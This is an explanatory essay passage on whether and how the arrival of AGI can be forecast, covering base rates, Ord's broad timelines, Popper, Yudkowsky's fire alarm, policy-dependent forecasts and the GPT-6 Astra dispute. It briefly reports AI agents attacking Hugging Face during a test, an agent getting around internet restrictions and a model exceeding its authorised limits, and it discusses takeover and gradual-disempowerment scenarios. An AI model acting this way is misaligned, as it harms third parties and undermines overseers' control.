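Gott used this argument to put the total lifespan of our species between 0.2 million and 8 million years. AI research has gone 70 years without producing AGI, so the same argument gives a 95 percent range of 1.8 to 2,730 years for the remaining wait, which would put AGI's arrival between 2028 and 4756.

Gott's argument also gives a 12.5 percent chance of AGI within ten years, almost the same as Laplace's rule. Their agreement isn't independent confirmation, because Laplace's rule approaches Gott's formula as the attempts become shorter.

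*Predicting Future Duration from Present Age*, a critique of Gott's proposal, finds "a grain of truth" in it but rejects his claim that it has universal predictive power. People usually know more about a thing than its age. Davidson gives the example of a building that has stood for a month. Gott's formula gives it an even chance of coming down within the next month, but most buildings last much longer.

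The assumption that we are asking at a random moment in the wait is especially doubtful for AI. Another commenter on *Report on semi-informative priors for AI timelines* argued that the number of people wondering when AGI will arrive is much higher near the end of the wait. If that number grows exponentially until AGI arrives, half of those people will live within one doubling time of its arrival. At 11 percent growth a year, the median wait would be between six and seven years, not 70.

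That correction isn't reliable either. Someone who had used the same growth rate in 2006 would also have expected AGI in six or seven years. Interest in AI can double many times without AGI being close. The argument works only for someone who already knows that the growth will continue until AGI arrives.

### What present systems can do

The main objection to all these methods is that they ignore what AI systems can do. Davidson's forecast is the one a person would make after going into isolation in 1956 and receiving only yearly reports on the number of researchers, the computing power they used and whether they had built AGI. That person would make the same forecast whether the best AI system could barely add or could already do most scientific research.

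Davidson agrees that this leaves out important evidence, which some people would call the most important. He offers the result as a starting point and expects people to adjust it. In 2021 he thought AI's abilities were a reason to lower the chance of AGI in the next few years, since no system came close to running a company or conducting scientific research. The simplest adjustment was to assume that AGI would not arrive by 2025, which reduced his estimate from 8 percent to 4.6 percent. He thought expert surveys and Cotra's compute forecast were reasons to raise the chance.

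Evidence about AI's abilities, such as the rapid growth in time horizons, now suggests a higher chance of AGI within ten years than base rates alone do. To include this evidence, a forecaster would multiply the odds of AGI within ten years by how many times more likely such progress is if AGI is that close than if it isn't. If such progress is ten times more likely, a starting chance of 2.6 percent becomes 21 percent, and one of 12 percent becomes 58 percent.

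The starting point still makes a large difference, but so does the factor of ten, which is invented here. Estimating it properly would require judging whether the trends in time horizons and computing power will continue, which is the dispute the base rate was supposed to avoid. Davidson accepts that his method isn't useful when better evidence is available. It would be a poor way to predict the number of transistors on a chip, which has grown steadily for decades. Base rates therefore matter most to people who doubt that progress towards AGI can be measured in the same way.

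A commenter on *Grokking semi-informative priors over AI timelines* also objected to the form of the model, arguing that AI research has no clear "first trial", let alone one with a sensible probability. Davidson replies to this kind of objection with a model in which researchers must complete several stages in order. If this model and the original give the same chance of AGI within the first century, their yearly chances of AGI differ by less than a factor of two after about 50 years.

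The two models agree only because neither contains any information about how many stages remain. Even a little such information can outweigh the base-rate calculation. Laplace's rule gives AGI a 20 percent chance by 2036, but if AGI were known to require three more unrelated breakthroughs, each as hard to predict as AGI itself, that chance would fall to 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2, or 0.8 percent.

### Ord's broad timelines

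A forecaster can use all this evidence and still end up with a wide range, as Ord (2026) argues in *Broad Timelines*, an essay for the research organisation Forethought. Ord, who proposed the half-life model of AI reliability, forecasts the arrival of AI that could take over the world if it had the wrong goals and that is doubling the rate of scientific and technological progress. He chose this target because most plans need to produce results before then. It is closer to a takeover than most milestones, though it marks when AI could take over rather than the takeover itself.

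Ord's median is 2038, and his 80 percent interval runs from three to 100 years away. He gives the next five years about a one in five chance. These figures imply a hazard rate of about 4 percent a year until 2031, between 6 and 7 percent from then until 2038, and less than 2 percent on average over the rest of the interval.

Ord's forecast is therefore as wide as one might expect from base rates, but it puts far more probability on the near future. With p at 1/300, Davidson's formula gives AGI a 1.3 percent chance in the next five years, about a fifteenth of Ord's figure. The two forecasts have different targets, but not different enough to explain the gap. People who agree that nobody knows the date can therefore still disagree about whether there is an emergency.

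Ord's first argument for a wide range is that well-informed people disagree. Ege Erdil, a co-founder of the AI company Mechanize and former researcher at Epoch AI, had a median estimate of 2045 for the automation of all remote work, while Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, expected AI smarter than almost all humans at almost everything in 2026 or 2027. Anyone with a narrow range has to assume that most people who disagree are wrong, although those people are often just as well informed and come from fields with different evidence.

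His second argument is that the forecasters themselves give wide ranges. Kokotajlo is known for expecting AI soon, but his 80 percent interval for AI that matches top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks ran from 2027 to beyond 2050. In later AI Futures Project forecasts for superintelligence, Kokotajlo's interval was 168 years wide and Lifland's was 137.

The second argument is stronger. Experts disagree partly because they are predicting the dates of different events, and combining their forecasts widens the range without showing that any one date is harder to predict. But Kokotajlo's interval is for a single milestone, so differences in definition can't explain its width.

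Some readers thought Ord's own target was too vague, since AI might be able to take over long before or after it doubled the rate of progress. He replied that a precise target can direct attention to the wrong thing. For example, a forecast of when AI can do 99 percent of remote jobs depends heavily on the hardest few, including jobs that employers might reserve for people for legal reasons. Those jobs may have little to do with when AI becomes dangerous.

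#### Planning without a date

Ord warns that officials given a wide range of dates may choose whichever one suits them, like a mayor who hears that a volcano has a 20 percent chance of erupting next year and carries on as if it won't. He also warns that they may wait for the uncertainty to clear, which probably won't happen until it is too late to do much.

He wants governments to do more to prepare for AI arriving soon. But he thinks people who already work on AI risk may be neglecting projects that take longer, such as founding a research field or training students. For example, a book takes about five years to have an effect. With a one in five chance that transformative AI comes first, the book keeps about 80 percent of the value it would otherwise have had. Plans for later dates also need to suit a different world, because by 2035 there could be different leading companies, high unemployment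 or a war over Taiwan.

One reader accepted the wide range but argued that most people should still concentrate on early dates, because early AI would be more dangerous, fewer people are preparing for it, and work aimed at it would usually remain useful if AI came late. In an interview with Wiblin, Ord agreed that such work is more concrete and more neglected but still recommended a mixture. Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026) argues that the case for concentrating on early dates overlooks important advantages of longer timelines. It separates the probability of each scenario from its leverage, meaning how much good a given strategy would do if that scenario happened.

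Much of this disagreement is about the probabilities. If transformative AI has a 20 percent chance of arriving within five years, work that helps only in that case needs more than four times the leverage of work that helps only later to be the better choice. The reader who favoured early dates gave a 50 percent chance that AI would fully automate AI research within five years. At 50 percent, any advantage in leverage would be enough, although this milestone is earlier than Ord's.

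## The view that the date cannot be known in advance

Davidson and Ord doubt that anyone can name the year of AGI, but both still give probabilities for it. More thorough sceptics think the date depends on things nobody can know yet, such as future scientific discoveries and future decisions by companies and governments.

### Popper and future knowledge

The philosopher Karl Popper made the best-known argument of this kind in *The Poverty of Historicism*, a set of articles from the 1940s that became a book in 1957. By historicism he meant theories, such as Marxism, that claim to find laws of history and foretell its next stage. His articles had argued only that this was a poor method. In the book's preface, which the blog post *Can we predict the future course of history?* quotes, he claimed to have shown that it was impossible "for strictly logical reasons". His reasoning was:

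1. The growth of human knowledge strongly influences the course of history.
2. Nobody can predict, by rational or scientific methods, how scientific knowledge will grow.
3. Therefore nobody can predict the future course of history.

According to a critique on the economics site Mises Wire, the key step in Popper's argument is his claim about future knowledge. Popper defended it by imagining a predictor (a person, a machine or a society of scientists) trying to work out its own future discoveries. To predict a discovery in full, the predictor would need to have made it already, so it would be present knowledge.

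Alasdair MacIntyre illustrated this with a story in *After Virtue* (1981). Someone in the Stone Age predicts that people will invent the wheel within ten years. A friend asks what a wheel is, so the forecaster describes the rim, the spokes and the hub, then realises that his prediction has failed because he has just invented the wheel.

Both arguments refute anyone who claims to know what a future discovery will be. But a forecaster can often predict what people will be able to do without knowing how they will do it. MacIntyre's character could have predicted that people would find an easier way to move heavy loads. Davidson's figure is that mathematicians settle about 1 in 170 notable conjectures a year. Someone who trusts that figure can predict that about three out of 500 will be settled next year, even if they can't prove any of them.

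Scaling laws are a more exact example. Before OpenAI finished training GPT-4, it predicted the model's final error in predicting text, according to its *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023). It trained much smaller models with the same methods and fitted a curve to their results:

error = a × C⁻ᵇ + c

C is the computation used in training, c is the error that no amount of computation can remove, and a and b come from the fit. The prediction was accurate even though the small models used at most a ten-thousandth of GPT-4's computation. If b is 0.15, as in the best-known scaling law, ten thousand times more computation cuts the removable part of the error to a quarter of its original size.

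Scaling laws don't fully answer Popper, because they describe what happens when developers do more of what they already know how to do. They also predict the wrong quantity for dating AGI. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an AI risk nonprofit that Yudkowsky co-founded, argues in *Why expect smarter-than-human AI to be developed any time soon?* that the measures in scaling laws reveal little of practical importance about what a system can do. MIRI considers attempts to match an amount of computing power to human-level intelligence almost purely speculative.

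METR's time horizons are better evidence against Popper's argument. They measure ability directly, and they kept growing exponentially while developers changed their methods several times. Nobody in 2019 could have described how companies would train AI systems in 2025. Knowledge can therefore grow at a regular rate for years even when its content is a surprise, though logic doesn't guarantee that the growth will stay regular.

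Popper wrote that his argument rules out predicting historical developments only to the extent that the growth of knowledge influences them. How far it rules out predicting the date of AGI therefore depends on how many new ideas AGI requires. MIRI reports Yudkowsky's guess that superintelligence is likely to take between zero and two more innovations as important as the transformer, the network design behind ChatGPT.

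Suppose such ideas arrive at random, once every eight years on average. If superintelligence requires one more, the 80 percent interval for the wait runs from ten months to 18 years. If it requires two, the interval runs from four to 31 years. If it requires none, the date depends mainly on money and computers, and Popper's argument has little force.

### Yudkowsky's missing fire alarm

Yudkowsky makes a more practical argument in *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence*, an October 2017 essay. He starts with a 1968 experiment in which the psychologists Bibb Latané and John Darley let smoke into a room where students were filling in questionnaires. Five of the eight groups of three did nothing, even when the smoke made them cough. Students reacted 75 percent of the time when alone, but only 10 percent of the time when sitting with two actors who ignored the smoke.

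Yudkowsky thinks the students were more afraid of looking foolish than of wasting effort. A fire alarm is weaker evidence of fire than smoke under a door, but it solves this problem because everyone hears it and knows that everyone else has heard it too. He expects many signs of progress in AI, but none that works like a fire alarm. When a computer beat the world chess champion in 1997, people learned something about progress in AI, but they also learned that chess was easier for machines than they had thought. Sceptics can explain away any later achievement in the same way.

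MIRI's *October 2017 Newsletter* (2017) quotes his conclusion: "You can either act despite that, or not act."

He gave three main reasons why the date is hard to foresee. Leading experts have misjudged inventions that were only a few years away. The best-informed project determines when an invention arrives, and most people know less than the leading experts. Researchers also judge how hard a problem is by their current tools, which improve quickly. In 2017 he thought a graduate student could do in a week what the whole field of neural networks could barely do five years earlier. He concluded that confident predictions of timing are rarely possible more than a year or two ahead.

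He also doubted that most experts had any model behind their dates. At a conference where a panel of well-known researchers had agreed that AGI was far off, he asked them for the least impressive thing they were very confident AI could not do within two years. After a silence, two of them answered. One said that a robot would not be able to empty a dishwasher without breaking anything. The other said that AI would not reach 80 or 90 percent on a test of ambiguous sentences, where it then scored between 50 and 60. Within months, a new method had reached about 70.

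One reader of the essay replied, correctly, that the absence of visible signs is still weak evidence that AGI is not close. An outsider who knows less than the leading project has a wider range of plausible dates, but some dates are still more likely than others.

Other readers suggested creating an alarm. People respond to fire alarms partly because schools drill them to, so one could ask researchers to name in advance what would convince them that AGI was near. Sarma and colleagues propose something similar for governments, which would reassess their plans if AI completed software projects lasting several weeks on its own, or if it automated more than half of AI research. An agreed trigger could reduce the social problem, though people still would not know how much time remained.

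In the essay, Yudkowsky thought it might become socially acceptable to say that AGI was ten years away only "very soon before the end". By 2024, the head of Google DeepMind was predicting "AGI-like systems" by around 2030, and Yann LeCun, a prominent sceptic at Meta, was saying human-level AI would take several years if not a decade. Unless the end is very near, Yudkowsky overestimated how long embarrassment would keep people from making such predictions.

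### What Wright, Fermi and Szilard knew

The essay's best example is Wilbur Wright, who told his brother in 1901 that powered flight was fifty years away and then helped achieve it in 1903. The story comes from Wright's own recollection, which Business Jet Traveler's *5 Bad Past Predictions about Aviation* dates to 1908. The website for Yudkowsky's 2025 book with Nate Soares, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, gives the figure as a thousand years instead of fifty. The remark sounds more like discouragement than a considered forecast.

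In May 1900, Wright wrote that he had for some years been "afflicted with the belief that flight is possible to man", according to Today in Science History's *Science Quotes by Wilbur Wright (7 quotes)*. He fits Yudkowsky's claim well, since he was right that flight was possible but badly wrong about the date.

In 1908 Wright also said that he had distrusted himself ever since and avoided predictions. But in a letter that January, *Wilbur Wright to Octave Chanute*, he still stood by a prediction that anyone else would need at least five years to solve the problem of flight independently. That same month, the French aviator Henri Farman flew a circuit of more than a kilometre.

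The physicist Enrico Fermi is a weaker example. He doubted whether a nuclear chain reaction in uranium was possible at all, and in 1939 he gave it only a 10 percent chance, three years before he oversaw the first one. *When Leo Szilard Saw the Future*, another page on the book's website, recounts that he first dismissed the idea with the word "Nuts!" Fermi later explained that the answer depended on how many neutrons a splitting uranium atom releases, and that a slightly different number could have made a chain reaction impossible. Nobody had measured that number precisely enough, so reasoning alone could not settle the question.

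Once physicists had the measurements and the United States had committed the money, insiders could forecast the date quite well. In December 1944, General Leslie Groves, who ran the American bomb project, told the army's chief of staff that the first uranium bomb should be ready by about 1 August 1945. The United States dropped it on Hiroshima on 6 August. This fits Yudkowsky's limit of a year or two and his point about who has the knowledge, because almost nobody outside the project could have made that forecast.

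Leo Szilard fits the claim better. He thought of the nuclear chain reaction in September 1933, more than five years before anyone discovered that uranium atoms could split. When he helped warn the American government about nuclear weapons in 1939, he could not have told it that the first would be ready to test in six years, as Yudkowsky and Soares point out in *When is this worrisome sort of AI going to be developed?*

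Three cases can show that such errors happen, but not how often they happen. Yudkowsky chose inventions that arrived sooner than experts expected. Forecasts of fusion power, which MIRI notes has been "twenty years away" for fifty years, erred in the other direction. To learn how common each kind of error is, someone would have to collect forecasts without knowing how they turned out.

### A certain outcome with an uncertain date

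Yudkowsky and Soares think it is easy to predict that superhuman AI built with anything like present methods would be lethal, but hard to predict when anyone will build it. In an earlier post, *Disjunctions, Antipredictions, Etc*, Yudkowsky wrote that he asked which outcomes were possible rather than what would happen, and that he expected very few outcomes to be inevitable.

A forecaster can be confident of an outcome without knowing its date. A reader of the fire-alarm essay gives the example of rolling a 20-sided die until it shows a 1. The player can be almost sure that a 1 will come up eventually, but the expected wait is always 20 more rolls, even just before the last one. The 80 percent interval for the wait runs from three rolls to 45, and watching the die does not narrow it.

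But the player knows a lot about the timing. The hazard rate is exactly 5 percent per roll, and the chance of still waiting after 90 rolls is 1 percent. Similarly, confidence that something will happen limits what a person can consistently believe about when it will happen. Someone who is 95 percent sure that superintelligence will arrive by 2100 must accept an average hazard rate of about 4 percent a year from the end of 2026.

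According to Jordan (1963), in *Philosophy and Ideology*, the Soviet theorist Nikolai Bukharin said that Marxists could predict the direction of social change but not its timing, because they did not claim to know its speed. He was certain that events had confirmed Marxist theory. A prediction without a deadline is almost impossible to refute, because a believer can always reply that a predicted revolution is still on its way.

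MIRI avoids this problem by giving a rough range. It would not be surprised if superintelligence arrived in two or five years, and it would be surprised if it were still more than twenty years away. If "surprised" means a chance of 10 percent, this range implies an average hazard rate of about 11 percent a year. MIRI's upper limit of twenty years is then far lower than Ord's, which is 100 years for a milestone that is probably easier to reach. People who say the date is unknowable can therefore hold a narrower forecast than people who argue for wide ranges, and they need evidence for it just as much. MIRI says it has no formal method for calculating a year. It relies on the speed of recent progress and the amount of money and talent now going into AI.

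### Forecasts that change what happens

Popper noticed a separate problem, that a prediction can influence the event it predicts, making it more likely or less. He called this the Oedipus effect, after the Greek myth in which an oracle warns a king that his son will kill him. The king abandons the child, who grows up without knowing his father and kills him in a quarrel. If everyone believed a forecast that share prices would rise for three days and then fall, they would sell on the third day, and prices would fall a day early.

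Moore's law shows how a forecast can help bring about what it predicts. In 1965 Gordon Moore observed that the number of components on a chip was doubling every year, and he later revised this to every two years. Chip companies began to treat the trend as a schedule. The industry's association based its technology plans on it so that companies, investors and governments could prepare for the same dates. Sarma and colleagues quote Moore calling it "more or less a self-fulfilling prophecy", because companies expected to fall behind if they didn't keep pace with the trend.

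AI forecasts could hasten or delay AGI. If people expect it by 2030, investors will pay for more data centres, which could bring it closer, but voters who are frightened may demand laws that delay it.

In an extreme case, no published date can be correct. Suppose AGI will arrive in 2030 unless a government intervenes, and the government will impose a ten-year delay if the leading forecast is earlier than 2035. Any forecast earlier than 2035 would then delay AGI until 2040, while a forecast of 2035 or later would cause no delay, and AGI would arrive in 2030.

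In 1954 the economists Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani showed that a correct public forecast does exist if people's reactions change smoothly with it. Suppose the government instead delays AGI by half a year for every year that the forecast falls short of 2040. The correct forecast F then satisfies

F = 2030 + (2040 − F)/2

which gives F = 2033⅓, or spring 2033. The government responds to that date with a delay of three years and four months, and the forecast comes true. This is a good answer to the claim that reflexivity makes prediction impossible in principle. In practice, a forecaster would have to know how governments, investors and rival companies would react, and nobody has a reliable formula for that.

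### Decisions nobody has taken yet

Many forecasts avoid the difficulty by assuming that nothing will interrupt progress. AI Impacts asks researchers when high-level machine intelligence will arrive if science continues without major disruption. Cotra left out government restrictions on chips. Anyone who extends METR's trend assumes that companies will keep training and releasing models at the usual pace. Readers who miss these conditions will mistake an estimate of when something could happen for a prediction of when it will.

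The events of 2026 made it clearer that the conditions matter. In July, OpenAI's agents attacked the AI company Hugging Face during a test of their hacking ability. OpenAI then paused part of its reinforcement learning (training that rewards success) for two weeks and kept its largest planned run on hold until 28 August, according to its *Path to Astra* (2026). In September it paused more training after another agent got around restrictions on internet access. It also shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, a model that had not reliably stayed within its authorised limits in internal tests, Reuters reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026).

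These pauses probably changed the date of AGI very little. At METR's fastest doubling time, two weeks of lost progress is about a sixth of a doubling, and a pause at one company doesn't stop its competitors. The shelved release may have affected forecasts more than progress. METR plots models by their release dates, so the public trend omits the abilities of a model that stays inside a company.

A coordinated slowdown would shift the date far more. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Dario Amodei of Anthropic called for outside evaluators inside AI companies, coordination across the industry on the pace of progress, and global cooperation. If such an agreement raised METR's doubling time from 131 days to 262 at the start of 2027, AI systems would reach a one-year time horizon in mid-2030 instead of autumn 2028. Amodei had earlier expected AI smarter than almost all humans by 2026 or 2027.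 He now argued for slowing down partly because, he wrote, AI was starting to improve itself across the industry. If others took his advice, his forecast would be less likely to come true.

It is hard to predict whether leaders will slow AI development. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, agreed that companies needed to pace the development of frontier AI, but President Trump vowed never to "stifle" AI, according to the Associated Press. MacIntyre thought that people cannot predict their own decisions while they are still making them. Outsiders can still estimate how leaders will decide, much as they estimate election results, but a single accident could change what leaders decide.

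### Forecasts that depend on policy

A forecaster who can't predict policy can give a separate forecast for each policy. Popper had no objection to this, since he accepted predictions that certain developments will follow under certain conditions. Sarma and colleagues recommend it because officials who are told that an event has a 20 percent chance of happening still don't know whether they can change that chance. They want forecasters to estimate how the dates would change with different investment, strategic and diplomatic choices.

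The table shows an invented forecast of this kind.

| Policy | Chance of the policy | Chance of AGI by the end of 2030 under it |
|---|---|---|
| No deliberate slowdown | 60% | 50% |
| Leading companies slow down together | 30% | 35% |
| Governments enforce a halt | 10% | 5% |

Multiplying across each row and adding the results gives an overall chance of 41 percent. If news from a summit raised the chance of a halt from 10 to 30 percent and lowered the chance of no slowdown to 40 percent, the overall figure would fall to 32 percent, even though nobody had learned anything about the technology. Readers who saw only the overall figure would not know why it had changed.

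The AI 2027 scenario uses a looser version of the same idea. It has two endings, which diverge when the leading company decides whether to slow down. In an interview published by Reboot as *The future is constructed, not predicted*, one speaker complained that the scenario "flattens the future into some very extreme binaries". Two branches are too few to cover what governments might do, though each extra branch requires another set of estimates.

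Conditional forecasts can also mislead officials, because governments are most likely to halt AI development when AGI looks close. Suppose AGI is equally likely to be close or far away. Without a halt, its chance of arriving by 2030 is 80 percent if it is close and 10 percent if it is far. A halt would cut either figure in half. Suppose also that governments impose a halt 60 percent of the time if AGI is close, but only 5 percent of the time if it is far. The chance of AGI by 2030 is then 37 percent when governments impose a halt and 31 percent when they don't, so a halt seems to make AGI more likely even though it halves the chance.

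To avoid this, forecasters must estimate what would happen if a government imposed the policy regardless of how close AGI looked. This causal question is harder to answer from past data. The answers are also harder to check afterwards, because only one policy will take effect and there will be no outcome to compare with the forecasts for the others.

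## The view that there is no single date

Even someone who makes a separate forecast for each policy assumes that AGI or a takeover will happen at a particular time. Some people reject that assumption and think AI could transform the world without people being able to agree on the year it arrived. If so, its arrival would have no single date, just as there is no single year when Latin became Italian.

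The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor made a well-known case for this view in *AGI is not a milestone*, a May 2025 essay in their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology. They argued that no level of AI ability will trigger sudden effects. They consider AI important, comparing it to electricity, but expect its economic effects to build up over decades. They think a company's announcement that it had built AGI would give nobody a reason to change their plans.

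### Effects depend on adoption

Narayanan and Kapoor contrast AGI with the atomic bomb. The scientists who built the bomb could be sure they had succeeded when it exploded, and its use soon changed the war. Narayanan and Kapoor expect that no test result would make AGI's arrival obvious, and that AGI would have little effect on the economy until people used it.

In *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan divides the path from a new capability to its effects into four stages. Researchers develop a method, companies turn it into products, early users learn what they are good for, and finally organisations and laws adapt. The last stage can be very slow. Narayanan and Kapoor point out in their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology, that air traffic control still relies on mid-twentieth-century technology, although the drawbacks of not modernising it have become obvious.

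The main historical example for this view is the slow spread of electricity. The economic historian Paul David (1990) found that only 3 percent of American homes had electric light in 1899, nearly two decades after the first central power stations opened. Electric motors supplied less than 5 percent of the mechanical power in factories that year, according to *New technologies take time to reach the productivity stats*, a summary of his work. Productivity growth did not speed up until the 1920s.

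Roots of Progress' *Big tech transitions are slow* explains part of the delay. A steam-powered factory ran all its machines from one central shaft, and replacing the steam engine with a large electric motor did little to change that. To benefit fully from electricity, owners had to redesign the whole factory, giving each machine its own motor and then rearranging the machines to suit the flow of work.

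A forecaster asked in 1880 when electricity would transform industry could reasonably have named either the opening of the first power stations or the productivity surge about 40 years later. Even a forecaster who knew exactly how electric motors would improve could not have dated the surge without knowing when owners would rebuild their factories.

### Uneven ability

There may also be no single point at which AI reaches human-level ability, because it is far better than people at some tasks and far worse at others. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine a much stronger version of o3, a model OpenAI released in April 2025. It would play chess better than any person by downloading a chess program, but it couldn't learn a new skill from experience without further training. It would meet some definitions of AGI but still fail badly at many real jobs.

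Averaging the scores doesn't solve this. Suppose one system scores 100, 100 and 10 on three kinds of work, and another scores 65 on all of them. The first has the higher average, 70 to 65. If the third kind of work counts double, the first system's average falls to 55, below the second's. The date when AI reaches human level therefore depends partly on how the kinds of work are weighted.

Narayanan and Kapoor find a different fault in each common type of definition. If AGI means outperforming people at most economically valuable work, whether a system qualifies depends on the world as well as the system. For example, whether AI can replace a medical researcher depends partly on whether people let it run large experiments on patients. If AGI means thinking as people do, nobody knows how to check whether a system does. If AGI means scoring well on tests, checking is easy, but developers can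 build systems that pass the tests without being much use elsewhere. They conclude that people could recognise AGI only in retrospect, and perhaps not even then.

Uneven ability doesn't rule out every threshold, though. HLMI covers every task, so it arrives when machines master the last one:

date of HLMI = latest of (date for task 1, date for task 2, …)

This date is well defined even if the abilities are uneven, as long as people agree on the list of tasks. But one very difficult task could delay it for decades, so it might not be the date people care about.

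AI's abilities could improve smoothly while most of their effect came near the end, when the last tasks were automated. Suppose AI does part of a project instantly while people do the rest at their usual speed. Automating half the work makes the project twice as fast, automating 90 percent makes it ten times as fast, and automating 99 percent makes it a hundred times as fast.

### Losing influence a little at a time

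*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes how people could lose control without machines seizing power at a particular moment, as they usually do in stories of AI takeover. This could happen even if no AI system planned it and no single advance in AI made it possible.

Kulveit and colleagues argue that economies and governments serve people fairly well largely because they need people to function. About 60 percent of American national income has gone to workers for over a century, and governments need taxpayers, officials and soldiers, any of whom can refuse to cooperate. If AI did this work instead, companies and governments would have less reason to care what people want. Kulveit and colleagues compare such a government to one that is funded by oil revenue and can ignore its citizens.

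Competition would push everyone to hand decisions to AI. A company that insisted on human decisions could lose business to a faster rival that used AI, so even managers who disliked the trend would have a reason to follow it. People might stay rich throughout, which would make their loss of influence harder to notice.

It would also be hard to say when AI systems had gained more influence than people. A politician might ask an AI system which law to pass, how to word it and what the existing law means, then sign the result. Kulveit and colleagues suggest tracking AI's share of the economy and the share of major corporate decisions made mainly by AI. The table uses an invented case to show how far apart such measures could be.

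| Measure | Year AI's share passes half |
|---|---|
| Major corporate decisions that follow an AI recommendation | 2028 |
| Major corporate decisions that AI makes without human approval | 2031 |
| The same decisions, weighted by the money involved | 2036 |
| Economic output | 2039 |

Nothing in this example identifies one of the four years as the true date of net predominance.

Narayanan and Kapoor agree that power doesn't follow automatically from ability, because people decide what AI systems may do. They infer that AI development has no critical point after which people can't stay in control. They expect companies to have good business reasons to keep AI under supervision, as they have had with self-driving cars. They want regulators to strengthen those reasons where necessary. Kulveit and colleagues expect competition to erode this supervision.

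According to the forum post *Is AI as normal technology a misnomer*, Narayanan described a future in which chief executives could defer to AI on most or all of their big decisions. AI could then have more influence over a company than its managers do, even if it remained a tool in name. Narayanan's expectations may leave more room for this than he intends.

Gradual loss of control isn't inevitable either. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticizes these scenarios for assuming uninterrupted technological progress. If the upheaval they describe also interrupted AI development, people might have time to regain influence.

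### The dispute over GPT-6 Astra

In September 2026 people disagreed about whether AGI had arrived, even though they could examine the system. When OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, its president, Greg Brockman, said "Welcome to the AGI era" and suggested people might later date AGI to around then. A few days earlier, his colleague Sam Altman had called AGI "a very poorly defined term", according to Hindustan Times' *GPT-6 Astra*.

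Jensen Huang, who runs the chip company Nvidia, said AGI had arrived but gave no definition, according to Expansión's *La AGI ha llegado* (2026). The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus replied that Astra still fell short of conventional definitions. Bauschard (2026), in *Did AGI Arrive Yesterday?*, settled on the term "Proto-AGI". Some 17 months earlier, the economist Tyler Cowen had said that he recognised o3 as AGI.

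Astra's results were uneven enough to support several of these opinions. Business Standard's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra revives AGI debate as autonomy, cyber skills improve* reports that it scored 100 percent on a test of building software exploits, 72.6 percent on operating a computer, 59.3 percent on office tasks and 41.4 percent on automating workflows with many steps. Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* reports that Astra did worse than its predecessor on tests of customer support and scientific programming.

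Even on a single test, Astra's score depended on the setup. ARC-AGI-3 has AI systems play unfamiliar games without instructions. Astra scored 99.9 percent when it could keep its reasoning from one move to the next, but 62.7 percent on the standard version, which removes that reasoning after each move. Treating either score as Astra's real ability requires deciding whether that memory should count as part of the system. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the test, said it was not claiming that Astra was AGI.

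The dispute supports Narayanan and Kapoor's view of the term AGI. More testing could settle some of the disagreement, such as how well Astra handles ordinary jobs, but not which definition to use. Some thresholds are less vague than others, since software that can't do physical work clearly isn't HLMI.

Narayanan and Kapoor were right that a claim of AGI gives people little to act on, but a specific dangerous ability can require action before it spreads through the economy. OpenAI judged that Astra was its first model to reach the "Critical" level for hacking ability in its safety rules, and it limited the model's most dangerous abilities to a small group of approved users.

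### Grading "AGI 2027"

Five weeks after Astra's launch, the investor Nathan Benaich published the 2026 edition of his annual State of AI Report. The last of its nine predictions was "AGI 2027", with no definition. Lee (2026) concludes in *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까* ("Will the AGI 2027 prediction be graded?") that nobody can grade the prediction.

This is surprising because Benaich's report grades its own predictions every year. It counted two of the previous year's ten as right, five as partly right and three as wrong. A prediction with several conditions had to meet all of them to count as right. One prediction was that AI agents would account for more than 5 percent of large retailers' online sales. People started shopping through agents, but on a smaller scale, so the prediction clearly failed.

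"AGI 2027" has no conditions that could fail, so the rule, applied literally, would count it as right whatever happened. Someone who thinks Astra was already AGI could call the prediction wrong for being too late, while someone using HLMI would probably call it wrong for being too early.

Benaich could still adopt a definition before the year begins. Lee cites the one used by the Forecasting Research Institute's panel, which requires AI to outperform the top tenth of professionals on 90 percent of non-physical work at no more than five times the human cost. The panel's experts gave a median of 2050, so the prediction is bold by that standard. Benaich could instead name a group of judges now and count the prediction as right if two thirds of them agree at the end of 2027. This would give a result, though it would measure opinion more than ability.

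Lee acknowledges that the prediction may be more a tenth-anniversary declaration than a measurement, and that leaving AGI undefined could be more honest than choosing a definition that decides the answer. The best solution may be to list several definitions in advance and report which ones AI had met, which would avoid that choice and still inform readers.

### Vague boundaries can have limits

A boundary can be vague and still be predictable. Nobody can name the second when dusk becomes night, but the change clearly falls between noon and midnight. Astronomers define three stages of twilight, which end when the sun is 6, 12 and 18 degrees below the horizon, and can predict the end of each to the minute.

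Forecasters can treat net predominance in the same way. In the invented table above, AI has less than half the influence by every measure before 2028 and more than half by every measure after 2039. A forecast of those two dates would be useful even though people could dispute whether AI predominates in the eleven years between them.

The argument that there is no single date weakens precise forecasts the most. Ord's 80 percent interval for transformative AI is 97 years wide, so eleven years of vagueness about the date is a fairly small part of his uncertainty. It would be the largest part for someone who claims to know the date to within two years.

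### How fast adoption could be

The case for slow adoption relies on evidence from earlier technologies, none of which could plan its own introduction. An electric motor couldn't redesign a factory, but an AI system might rewrite a company's software, train its staff and suggest how to reorganise the business.

Narayanan and Ajeya Cotra debated a similar point in Asterisk's *Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?* Narayanan said AI can learn to handle unusual cases, but often only by doing real work inside real organisations, which limits how fast it can learn. Cotra asked whether more capable systems might instead apply what they had learned in areas where data is easy to collect. If they could, companies would need much less time to adapt AI to each new job.

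Even then, the slowest remaining step would limit the total time. Suppose adoption requires eight years of technical work and reorganisation, then four years of legal changes. If AI makes the first part eight times faster, the total falls from twelve years to five. Making that part a thousand times faster would save less than one more year.

ChatGPT's rapid early growth suggests that AI can spread quickly, but Narayanan and Kapoor reply that ChatGPT took about another year to grow from 100 million users to 200 million, and that trying a product is different from changing how one works. They also note that nearly a year after OpenAI introduced models that reason at length before answering, fewer than 1 percent of users chose them on any given day.

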